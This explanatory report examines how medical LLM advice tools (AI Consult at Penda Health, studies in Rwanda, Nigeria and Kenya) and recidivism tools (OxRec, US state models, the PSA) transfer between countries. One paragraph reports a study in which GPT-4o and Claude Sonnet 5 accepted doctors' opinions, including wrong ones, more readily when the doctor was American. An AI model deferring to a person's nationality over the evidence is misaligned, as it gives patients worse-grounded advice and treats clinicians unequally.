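The doctors' scores were closer to the models' on local conditions than on medical guidelines, but o3 still scored higher than the doctors. This is good evidence that a model can adapt its written advice to Kenya when prompted to.

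The comparison was not entirely fair to the clinicians. More than half of the Kenyan doctors had under a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand, in about 10 to 15 minutes each. In Rwanda, the raters seemed to favour the models' longer, more structured answers, and the clinicians lost many of their marks for leaving things out, though a short answer can still lead to the right treatment. In both studies, a health worker had already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts, which is often the hardest part of a consultation.

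All these models are well behind those of late 2026. Publication is so slow that a Nigerian test of ChatGPT-3.5, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026, four years after the model's release. Newer models probably have better medical knowledge. OpenAI reports that o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's own test of realistic health conversations. But a model with a better score may still lack information about which drugs a rural clinic has in stock.

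### Changing only the language or the country

Rutunda's team also asked the models 105 of the questions in Kinyarwanda. They had to drop Meditron, a specialised medical model, because its answers were unusable. The other four scored 0.15 points lower than in English and still beat the clinicians. This small drop is only a rough estimate because the English and Kinyarwanda scores come from different questions. Answers in Kinyarwanda cost about a quarter more, because the models split its words into more pieces and developers charge by the piece, but each answer still cost less than half a US cent.

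Kinyarwanda may not be typical of African languages. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compares models' answers in English and Hausa on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and checks them against Nigeria's national guidelines. The models did not reliably reply in the language of the question.

The language of a question can also change the advice. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much newer model, was given the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) in six languages. It recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The paper attributes this to the model inferring a country from the language and applying that country's habits, since Japanese patients usually go to a clinic first. This would suit a patient in Japan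 but not a Japanese speaker in Nairobi. Many African clinicians write in English, so a prompt that doesn't name the country might draw advice meant for Americans. However, the test used only one set of symptoms.

Some variation between countries may be desirable. In a survey reported in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 57% of American medical professionals preferred answers that adapt to the language of the question over answers that stay the same, compared with 47% of Spanish and 35% of German professionals. A difference between two answers therefore does not prove that either is wrong, and researchers need a local standard, such as the Nigerian guidelines, to identify errors.

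In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) gave two small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, health details of 284 people in Bangladesh and asked whether each had chronic kidney disease. Both models were right about 156 people, 65 of whom had the disease. The researchers then ran these 156 cases again with 25 other countries, changing nothing else in the prompt.

Qwen3 still recognised all 65 patients with kidney disease when the prompt named India or Pakistan, but only 51 when it named Afghanistan and 50 when it named Norway or Iceland. Mistral missed at most two patients whichever country was named, but when the prompt named the United Arab Emirates, it wrongly labelled 20 of the 91 people without the disease as having it. These shifts did not follow the real rates of kidney disease. If they had, they might have been reasonable, since a doctor might suspect a disease less where it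 is rare.

Munira and Kabir kept only the cases that both models had answered correctly for Bangladesh, so changing the country could only make the results worse. The study therefore doesn't show that the models work best for Bangladeshis. Both models are far smaller than the ones clinics would normally use over the internet.

Larger models can be sensitive to nationality too. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) varied the nationality of a doctor who gave the model an opinion. GPT-4o accepted a correct answer from an American doctor in 74.4% of cases and from a Cameroonian doctor in 69.8%. It also accepted wrong answers more often from the American (10.9% against 8.4%), so the quality of the advice does not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, also followed American doctors the most.

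### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health is a network of clinics in Nairobi that treats mostly low- and middle-income patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks the clinical officers' work. Whenever a clinician completes a key part of the patient's record, the tool sends the record to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

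Penda adapted GPT-4o to Kenya without retraining it. Its staff wrote a prompt that described the diseases common in Kenya, the clinics' own procedures and the main points of local guidelines, and gave examples of when to use each colour. After clinicians complained, the staff changed the prompt so that the tool stopped asking for tests the clinics could not do. In a survey at the end of the study, one clinician still reported problems with the advice on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies and asked for Kenyan guidelines on them. Another wanted the tool to include locally available drugs.

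The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 at 15 clinics, and the first month was a settling-in period. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the totals for its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

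| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

The error rates are approximate, calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits per avoided error that Korom and colleagues report. They are also uncertain because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but this disagreement doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

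The benefit depended on management as well as on the model. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how their rates of unresolved red warnings compared with their colleagues' rates. By the end, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits, down from 35–40%.

A bigger worry is that the raters saw only the clinicians' notes. The tool encourages fuller notes, and its users' notes were about a fifth longer by the end of the study. A fuller note can earn a better rating even if the patient receives the same care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) raises the related objection that a reviewer who reads the notes later cannot know what the health worker missed or chose not to record.

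For that reason, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* also used laboratory tests and the judgement of doctors who examined the same patients. The study took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and used OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials. Health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients after reading the model's feedback, so any errors about local conditions could quickly affect treatment.

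In Nairobi, Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than 40% of them. Among those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received unsuitable drugs were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had hoped for medicine. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

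OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Of the 18 authors, ten worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. These employees had an obvious interest in a good result, although random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much it could affect the numbers.

### Effects on patients

A second trial at Penda, funded by the Gates Foundation, measured patient outcomes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. Several authors worked for Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

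The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

The 16 clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or no benefit.

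The trial could not determine whether the tool reduced treatment failures, because so few treatments failed. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. An effect of that size would prevent about 2,000 failures a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. That would be a worthwhile gain for a tool that cost about four US cents per patient.

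In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool again did better than those without it, with about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions. Among feverish patients, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and the rates of incorrect malaria prescriptions were also similar. Some of these comparisons are based on small numbers.

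These results can reasonably be read in two ways. The hopeful reading is that general models already transfer better than models built on one hospital's data, many of which stop outperforming clinicians when used elsewhere. The Kenyan physicians considered 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. The weak effect on patients would then have other causes. Most people with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, and clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of those 1,000 cases.

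A sceptic could argue that the good ratings miss local errors that would show up only in patients' outcomes. The physicians reviewed only the warnings GPT-4o had given, so they could not count the locally important diseases it had failed to mention. The notes became much better while patients' health showed hardly any measurable change, as one would expect if the tool mainly improved the paperwork.

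The evidence favors the hopeful view of the models' medical knowledge, since local physicians in two Kenyan studies approved of most of the advice. It is still unclear whether that knowledge improves patients' health. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit, and rare benefits are easy to miss. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one clinical officer said the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

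Penda is also an unusually favourable place for such a tool because it is a private urban network with electronic records, regular audits and its own technical staff. A rural public clinic has more room for improvement but might not be able to run the tool.

Neither Penda study compared AI Consult with a version that lacked the Kenyan instructions, so nobody knows how much of its quality depends on those instructions. Researchers could find out without a large trial by running both versions on the same stored records. Kenyan physicians with access to the patients' later test results could then judge which warnings were right and what each version had missed.

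## A Swedish reoffending tool in the Netherlands, Tajikistan and England

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) is one of the few reoffending tools that researchers have tested in a poorer country. It estimates the chance that someone leaving prison will commit a violent offence within one or two years. Its developers built it on Swedish records and later helped to test it in the Netherlands, Tajikistan and England. In all three countries it ranked people by risk a little less well than in Sweden. Its predicted risks were too high in the Netherlands and far too low in Tajikistan and England until the researchers corrected them with local data.

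### Swedish registers and the OxRec formula

Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, studied 47,326 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used personal identification numbers to link each prisoner to national registers, including registers of convictions and of hospital psychiatric diagnoses since 1973. They built the tool with data from 37,100 of these people and tested it on the other 10,226, who lived in other parts of Sweden.

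OxRec has 14 predictors:

- Criminal history: length of imprisonment, whether the latest offence was violent, and any earlier violent crime.
- Social circumstances: sex, age, immigrant status, marital status, education, employment, income and the deprivation of the person's neighbourhood.
- Health: alcohol or drug use disorder, any other mental disorder, and any severe mental disorder.

The weights come from a Cox regression, a method for studying the time until an event, in this case the first new conviction for a violent crime. The formula is:

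risk = 1 − S^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the predictors and the b's are their weights, as in logistic regression. S is the baseline, the probability that a person whose weighted sum is zero does not reoffend violently during the period. In Sweden, S is 0.7992 for one year and 0.6775 for two, so such a person has a risk of about 20% within a year and 32% within two. The exponential turns any other sum into a multiple of the baseline rate of reoffending. A sum of −1.5, for example, gives a rate of e^−1.5, or about 0.22, times the baseline.

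### Rankings and risk levels abroad

The Dutch test was the largest of the three. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) used national records of 9,072 people who had left prison and 6,329 on probation. For *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, health professionals interviewed prisoners in two Tajik cities shortly before their release, and the researchers followed 970 of them for a year. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used police and prison records of 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police force's area.

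| Country | People tested | Violent reoffending | AUC before updating | AUC after updating | Changes to the Swedish formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10,226 | 12% in one year, 21% in two | 0.75 (one year), 0.76 (two years) | Not updated | None |
| Netherlands (prisoners) | 9,072 | 8% in one year, 16% in two | 0.68 (two years) | 0.68 | New baseline, weights multiplied by 0.76 |
| Tajikistan | 970 | 15% in one year | 0.69 (one year) | 0.70 | New baseline, weights multiplied by 0.81, new weights for sentence length |
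| England | 1,770 | 31% in one year, 43% in two | 0.71 (one and two years) | 0.71 | New baseline, weights multiplied by 0.67 (one year) or 0.54 (two years) |

The Swedish study also reports a figure of 0.74 for its whole follow-up period. In the Netherlands and England, researchers only recalibrated the tool, which left the AUC unchanged. In Tajikistan, they also gave one predictor new weights, so the AUC could change, but the gain of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

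An AUC of about 0.70 is typical of reoffending tools. It means that in about three in ten random pairings of a person who reoffended with one who did not, the tool gives the higher score to the person who did not.

The errors in the risk levels were much larger. *Violent reoffending in people released from prison* (Beaudry, 2022), the doctoral thesis behind the Tajik and English studies, gives the number of people the original formula predicted would reoffend. In Tajikistan, it predicted that 31 people would reoffend within a year, and 144 did. In England, it predicted 152 within one year and 251 within two, but the recorded numbers were 550 and 765. Beaudry and colleagues describe the actual risk in England as two to three times the predicted risk, but by these counts it was 3.6 times the prediction for one year and three times for two.

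The Tajik error is surprising because the base rate there (15%) was close to the Swedish one (12%). A prison service that compared only these rates might have raised every prediction by a quarter, which would have increased the expected number from 31 to 39, still far below the actual 144. The formula had given the Tajik prisoners an average risk of about 3% because they looked low-risk by Swedish standards. Only 11% had been in prison for violence before, whereas 53% of the Swedish prisoners had an earlier conviction for it. The Tajik prisoners were also more likely to have had a job and to have finished school. A correction therefore has to start from the average risk the formula gives local people, which requires their individual records. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the size of the error closely matched the difference in base rates.

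The studies all call their measure of this error "calibration in the large", but they use different scales, so the values can't be compared directly. In the Dutch study, the measure is the ratio of predicted to actual offences, and a perfect result is 1. In the Tajik and English studies, a perfect result is 0, and the values before updating were 1.76 and 1.72 respectively. Those values are consistent with a difference in log odds. On that scale, 1.76 would mean that the actual odds of reoffending were about 5.8 times the predicted odds, which is close to what the Tajik counts imply.

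The Tajik paper also reports calibration figures for the updated tool inconsistently. The abstract gives a calibration in the large of 1.09, which on the log-odds scale would mean that the actual odds of reoffending were still about three times the predicted odds. The main text gives 0, and reports 1.09 as the calibration slope. The main text is probably right, because choosing a new baseline to fit the data brings the average prediction into line with the average outcome.

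### One weighted sum, four risks

Suppose a person has a weighted sum of −1.5. The Swedish formula for one year works out as follows:

1. e^−1.5 = 0.223
2. 0.7992^0.223 = 0.951
3. 1 − 0.951 = 0.049, or about 5%

The Tajik formula has a baseline of 0.4708 and multiplies the sum by 0.8093. It also adds a constant for the two predictors that the Tajik records lacked, but this is so close to zero (−0.0006) that it makes no difference here. For someone in the reference category of sentence length, which in the Tajik version is under 66 months, the steps are:

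1. 0.8093 × −1.5 = −1.214
2. e^−1.214 = 0.297
3. 0.4708^0.297 = 0.800
4. 1 − 0.800 = 0.200, or 20%

Both baselines are for one year, so the results are comparable. The original Swedish study used a 10% threshold for one-year risk. At that threshold, the unadjusted formula would have classed this person as low-risk, although people in Tajikistan with the same sum had about a one in five chance of returning to prison for violence.

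The same sum can be put through the other two recalibrated formulas, with any missing predictor counted at its Swedish average.

| Formula for one year | Baseline (S) | Multiplier | Risk at a sum of −1.5 | Risk at a sum of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.7992 | 1 | 5% | 13% |
| Netherlands | 0.8863 | 0.7644 | 4% | 8% |
| Tajikistan | 0.4708 | 0.8093 | 20% | 40% |
| England | 0.4643 | 0.6745 | 24% | 42% |

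Most of the difference between the countries' predictions comes from the baseline. The multipliers are all below 1, so they bring high and low scores closer together. The second person's risk is about 2.6 times the first person's in Sweden, twice in Tajikistan and 1.7 times in England.

In England this rescaling may have gone too far. According to Beaudry, the one-year calibration slope was 0.98 before updating, close to the ideal of 1, and 1.24 afterwards, a sign that the predictions had become too moderate. The charts in the published paper show the same problem, with predicted risk slightly too high for the people least likely to reoffend and too low for those most likely to. Changing only the baseline might have been enough.

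### A threshold of 15% in Tajikistan

After the update, the Tajik study tested several thresholds. At 15%, sensitivity was 60% and specificity was 65%. Of the 970 people, 144 reoffended and 826 did not.

| Threshold | Reoffended, flagged | Reoffended, missed | Did not reoffend, flagged | Did not reoffend, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 127 | 17 | 520 | 306 |
| 15% | 86 | 58 | 289 | 537 |
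| 20% | 59 | 85 | 157 | 669 |

At the 15% threshold, the tool flags 375 people, of whom 86 (23%) reoffend. Picking 375 people at random would find about 56 reoffenders, roughly 30 fewer. Of the 595 people the tool does not flag, 58 (10%) reoffend. This difference could help a prison service decide whom to offer help first. But to help everyone flagged, the service would need places for 39% of people leaving prison, and more than three-quarters of those given places would not have reoffended within the year anyway.

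The harm from these errors depends on what happens to the people flagged. An unnecessary extra year in prison does far more harm than an unnecessary offer of drug treatment. In the Swedish study, Fazel and colleagues warned that the tool has low accuracy for individuals and does not justify preventive detention. They proposed using it to direct people to treatment, especially for addiction. Its value would then also depend on how well the treatment works, and Beaudry found that common psychological programmes in prisons have at best modest effects on reoffending.

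### Different records of reoffending

Each country's legal system determined which acts the researchers could count.

| Country | What counted as violent reoffending | Where the records came from |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A new conviction | National crime register |
| Netherlands | A new conviction | National criminal records |
| Tajikistan | A new prison sentence | Police and prison records |
| England | A police suspicion or a new conviction | Records of one regional police force |

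The English definition is the broadest, which probably explains much of the 31% rate. Beaudry and colleagues note that official reoffending rates in England and Sweden are similar, and they expect the original formula would have fitted better if both studies had defined reoffending the same way. Recalibration cannot separate a real difference in violence from a difference in counting, so the new baseline includes both. The English version of OxRec therefore estimates the chance that police will at least suspect someone of violence. A parole board that read its percentages as the chance of a conviction would overestimate that chance.

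One reason to count suspicions is that many violent acts never lead to a conviction. But suspicions also depend on whom the police watch. In the English study, the data on drug use, alcohol and mental disorder came from warnings that police officers and custody staff entered in the same database. People the local police know well are likely to have more warnings and to come under suspicion more often. This could make the tool appear better at predicting violence than it is. Beaudry recommends a further test that counts only convictions, partly because they should be less affected by bias in the system.

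A larger English study may show how much the definition of violence matters. In *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending*, Dickson, Short and colleagues (2026) plan to use linked crime and education records of people released between 2008 and 2021, with offence codes that match the Swedish definition. Their data also include education and income, which the Thames Valley study lacked. Their abstract, dated July 2026, gives no results.

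The 15% rate in Tajikistan is a low estimate because the researchers had individual records only for people sentenced to custody, so violent offences that led to a fine or a suspended sentence did not count. Of the 147 people who returned to prison for any offence, 144 had committed a violent one. That share is much higher than in Sweden, where 44% of people had a new conviction of some kind within a year but only 12% had one for violence. The Tajik study suggests that this is because non-violent crimes are less likely to lead to prosecution in countries such as Tajikistan. But 37% of the same prisoners had just served a sentence for a non-violent offence, so courts there do imprison people for such crimes. Some returns may have been misclassified, or prosecution may have changed during the follow-up.

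### Substitutes for missing predictors

None of the three countries' data included all 14 predictors in their Swedish form. The Dutch data lacked immigrant status and severe mental disorder, the Tajik data lacked immigrant status and neighbourhood deprivation, and the English data lacked education, income and severe mental disorder. The researchers mostly gave everyone the Swedish average for a missing predictor. The formula can then still be used, but that predictor no longer helps to distinguish one person's risk from another's. The loss was small in Tajikistan, because immigrant status and neighbourhood deprivation have the weakest effects in the Swedish formula.

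Other predictors were defined differently from country to country. A Swedish prisoner counted as having an alcohol disorder if a specialist had diagnosed one. In the Netherlands, a note that the person was "drinking a lot" was enough, and in Tajikistan the interviewers asked about drinking in the past year. Tajikistan had few psychiatric records, so the researchers used two short mental health questionnaires and chose the cut-off scores with the Swedish rates in mind. Even so, 48% of the Tajik prisoners counted as having a mental disorder, compared with 22% of the Swedish ones. The researchers also replaced the Swedish income bands with a single threshold, the international poverty line of $1.90 a day.

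Sentence length caused the most trouble. In Sweden, 69% of prisoners had served less than six months. In Tajikistan, only three of the 970 prisoners had served so little, and 85% had served two years or more. The researchers redrew the bands so that most Tajik prisoners fell into the lowest one, now under 66 months, as most Swedish prisoners had. The rates of reoffending relative to the lowest band show that the Swedish weights still did not fit.

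| Band | Sweden | Relative rate | Tajikistan | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Under 6 months | 1 | Under 66 months | 1 |
| Second | 6–12 months | 0.85 | 66–72 months | 1.13 |
| Third | 12–24 months | 0.69 | 72–84 months | 1.82 |
| Highest | 24 months or more | 0.55 | 84 months or more | 0.50 |

In Sweden, the reoffending rate fell steadily as time served increased, while in Tajikistan it rose and then fell. One possible reason given in the Tajik study is a mass amnesty in October 2019, when the government pardoned most prisoners and released them early while the researchers were still recruiting. After that, a long sentence on file no longer meant a long time in prison. The amnesty may also have freed people who would otherwise have stayed in prison longer.

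In response, the researchers estimated new weights for sentence length. These improved the fit but may describe an unusual year. In the updated formula, a sentence of 72 to 84 months adds 0.5949 to the sum, which would raise the predicted risk for the person in the worked example from 20% to about 30%. Only 64 people in the data had sentences of that length, and people who serve their full sentence may not resemble them. A prison service that adopted the formula today would apply weights affected by the 2019 amnesty to people the amnesty did not cover.

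### How far the tool transfers

Beaudry and colleagues conclude that OxRec is transportable to other populations and countries after recalibration. The evidence on ranking supports this fairly well, since the tool kept an AUC of about 0.70 in three countries with very different prisoners, even with crude substitutes for several predictors. The researchers also published the full formula and set out their methods in advance, which is rare for tools of this kind. But they go too far when they write that the tool worked in Tajikistan without new weights for individual predictors, because the Tajik study re-estimated the weights for sentence length.

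Other weights seem to differ between countries. The thesis gives hazard ratios, each of which is the rate of reoffending among people with a trait divided by the rate among similar people without it.

| Predictor | Sweden | England | Tajikistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest offence was violent | 1.53 (1.46–1.59) | 1.08 (0.90–1.30) | 4.40 (2.58–7.50) |
| Earlier violent crime | 2.41 (2.29–2.54) | 2.37 (1.88–2.99) | 1.89 (1.22–2.92) |
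| Drug use disorder | 1.51 (1.44–1.59) | 1.30 (1.09–1.55) | 2.46 (1.61–3.78) |
| Employed before prison | 0.68 (0.63–0.72) | 0.94 (0.77–1.15) | 0.77 (0.51–1.17) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Earlier violence predicted new violence in all three countries, although in Tajikistan only earlier imprisonment counted. A violent latest offence predicted new violence strongly in Tajikistan, moderately in Sweden and hardly at all in England. These intervals do not overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The updated formulas still use the Swedish weight for this predictor, adjusted only by the multiplier applied to all predictors. They therefore probably understate the difference between violent and non-violent offenders in Tajikistan and overstate it in England. The overall ranking can remain accurate despite such errors because it combines many predictors.

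The claim about percentages has weaker support. In each country, the researchers recalibrated the tool and then measured its calibration on the same people. A good result was therefore almost certain, and it doesn't show that the formula will fit another group of prisoners. The risk that it won't is greatest in Tajikistan, where a new baseline, a multiplier and three new weights all rest on 144 reoffenders. Beaudry also explains that the 15% threshold was meant to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which again relies on the outcomes in the test data. Applying the updated formula, unchanged, to people released in a later year would be a much better test.

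The three foreign tests are also not independent, because Seena Fazel, who led the development of OxRec, is an author of all of them. The Tajik paper declares this and adds that he has received no payment connected with the tool. Still, studies by a tool's own developers tend to report better results than independent ones. Beaudry makes the same criticism of the OASys Violence Predictor, which probation officers in England and Wales already use. That tool has a reported AUC of 0.72, so OxRec is not clearly better at ranking offenders in England by risk. OxRec's advantages are that it takes less than ten minutes and that its calibration is public.

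### Errors in Dutch probation offices

The Netherlands has used OxRec in real cases since 2018, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2026). Probation officers, who advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people, first formed their own judgement of the risk and then compared it with the tool's estimate.

In February 2026, the country's justice inspectorate reported in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that formulas in this system had been swapped, so it had never predicted reoffending accurately. The inspectors calculated that about a quarter of recommendations had relied on a wrong estimate of risk. According to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, the faults affected about 21% of the estimates for any reoffending and 6% of those for violence.

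The published Dutch formulas differ for prisoners and people on probation, and for violent and any reoffending. Using the wrong one can change the estimated risk considerably. With a weighted sum of zero, the two-year risk of any reoffending is about 56% in the prisoners' formula and 44% in the probation formula. The Dutch validation study could not have revealed a fault in the probation service's software, because the researchers calculated the scores themselves. To find one, the service would have had to compare the scores its officers saw with a separate calculation or with whether people later reoffended.

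The inspectorate also warned that using two of the predictors, income and neighbourhood, could lead to indirect discrimination. Removing the neighbourhood score should reduce accuracy only slightly, since Fazel and colleagues put its contribution to the Swedish risk score at less than 1%. Income matters somewhat more, since with the Swedish weights a low income instead of a medium one raises the predicted rate of violent reoffending by about 16%.

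The probation services agreed to pause OxRec in February 2026 and to have colleagues check one another's advice in the meantime. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security planned to bring the tool back after repairs and expected to report to parliament that autumn.

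## Reoffending models between US states, and State v. Loomis

OxRec lost some accuracy when moved between countries. Reoffending models can also lose accuracy between US states, which share a federal constitution but have their own criminal laws, courts and police. For *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), Wang, Han and colleagues tested models from Kentucky on defendants in a Florida county, and vice versa. They found that each place's own models ranked its defendants by risk more accurately. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known ruling on such tools, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score that the state had not validated on its own offenders, as long as a written warning came with it.

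### Models swapped between Kentucky and Florida

Wang's team used records of 1,954 defendants from Broward County, Florida, who were scored in 2013 and 2014, and about 250,000 from Kentucky who were interviewed between 2009 and 2018. They used nine methods, from short points tables to random forests, to predict six types of new offence within six months and within two years. The predictors were mainly age and criminal history. The team also tested each state's models on the other state's defendants, using only the predictors that both datasets contained.

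The Broward dataset counted any new charge as reoffending, while the Kentucky dataset counted a new charge only if it led to a conviction. On these definitions, 45.5% of the Broward defendants and 20.4% of the Kentucky ones reoffended within two years. For violent offences, the rates were 21.0% and 3.4%.

The table gives AUCs for any new offence within two years.

| Method | Broward model in Broward | Kentucky model in Broward | Kentucky model in Kentucky | Broward model in Kentucky |
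|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.664 |
| Random forest | 0.657 | 0.619 | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| XGBoost | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
| Points table | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |

With all nine methods, the model trained elsewhere did worse than the local one, by 0.03 to 0.06 in Broward and 0.05 to 0.12 in Kentucky. As with the epilepsy models, comparing one model's scores in the two places would be misleading, because the Broward random forest scored higher in Kentucky (0.701) than in Broward (0.657) but still did worse than the local Kentucky model.

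The loss in Broward is the stronger evidence, because models trained on fewer than 2,000 local people beat Kentucky models trained on more than a hundred times as many records. The loss in Kentucky is harder to interpret, because the Broward models came from another state and had far less training data. Training a model on 2,000 randomly chosen Kentucky defendants would have separated the two causes. For violent offences within two years, most methods lost only 0.01 to 0.04 in Broward, which could be chance in such a small sample.

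### Age and criminal history in the two places

Wang and colleagues suggest that age explains much of the loss. In Broward, reoffending was most common among people aged 18 to 29, while in Kentucky it peaked in the early to mid-thirties. The simplest models show what such a difference can do to a prediction. Both points tables for any offence within two years award up to three points and use the same formula:

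probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

Scores of zero, one, two and three points mean predicted risks of reoffending of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The Broward table gives one point each for being 31 or younger, for four or more earlier misdemeanour charges and for any charge in the past three years. The Kentucky table does not use age and gives one point each for reaching two, three and five earlier arrests.

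| Person | Broward table | Kentucky table |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, one earlier charge, last year | 2 points, 50% | 0 points, 12% |
| Aged 45, five earlier arrests, all for felonies and more than three years ago | 0 points, 12% | 3 points, 73% |

The two tables put these people in opposite order. Recalibration would not change that.

The age explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it against the others they mention, which include local laws, prosecution, social services and climate. They also write that none of the Kentucky points tables uses age, but the tables they print for violent offences and for felonies both do.

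Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in definitions may account for part of the loss. It affected the predictors as well as the outcome, since an earlier charge without a conviction counted in Broward but not in Kentucky. The Kentucky court records also include charges that did not end in conviction, so researchers could apply the Broward definitions to them and repeat the swap.

### A national tool in New Mexico

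Instead of moving a model from state to state, developers can build it on data from many states at once. A similar approach worked well for the African epilepsy questionnaire. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) this way, for decisions on release before trial. The PSA scores the risk of missing court and of a new offence, and flags people at higher risk of violence. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the data came from seven states, including Florida and Kentucky, and from two federal sources.

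The PSA's accuracy still varied between places despite its pooled training data. Wang and colleagues found that its AUC for predicting any offence within two years was 0.605 in Broward and 0.711 in Kentucky, lower than that of their best local model in each place. The comparison puts the PSA at a slight disadvantage because it is meant to predict what happens before trial, not over a fixed two years.

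The newest large test, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), covered 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. Of the people in the lowest risk category for new offences, 92% had no new charges or arrests before their cases closed, compared with about 60% in the highest. In the lowest risk category for missed hearings, 90% came to court, compared with 48.5% in the highest. The PSA therefore sorted people usefully on both risks in a state that had supplied none of its state datasets, but it did worse at predicting violence.

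Those results cover only two of the study's six districts because the jail records from the other four were too unreliable to use. Excluding those districts reduced the sample from a possible 53,268 cases. Courts there were using the tool without records good enough to check it, a problem more often associated with poorer countries.

A local study can also find faults in individual predictors. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reported AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 in the New Mexico county, where the PSA's age items had almost no relationship with new offences. The PSA adds two points for anyone aged 22 or younger, so young defendants there were getting higher scores for little reason.

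### How state practice enters the data

Police, prosecutors and courts shape what a dataset contains, and their practices vary from state to state as well as between countries.

As in the English test of OxRec, the records depend partly on whom the police watch. Extra arrests for the same behaviour raise both the criminal-history score and the recorded reoffending rate. Wang and colleagues cite New York City's stop-and-frisk programme as a policy that could change who is arrested and for what. A model that counts only convictions depends less on police decisions and more on prosecutors and plea bargains.

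Prosecutors decide which charges to file, how serious to make them and when to drop them. Severson and colleagues point out that the timing matters for pretrial tools, because a defendant can only "fail" while the case is open. In Kentucky the average wait was 109 days, but some cases took more than three years. If a person's chance of a new arrest is 10% over 100 days, it is about 19% over 200 days at the same daily rate. A court that took 200 days per case would therefore record nearly twice as many failures as one that took 100, even if the defendants were identical.

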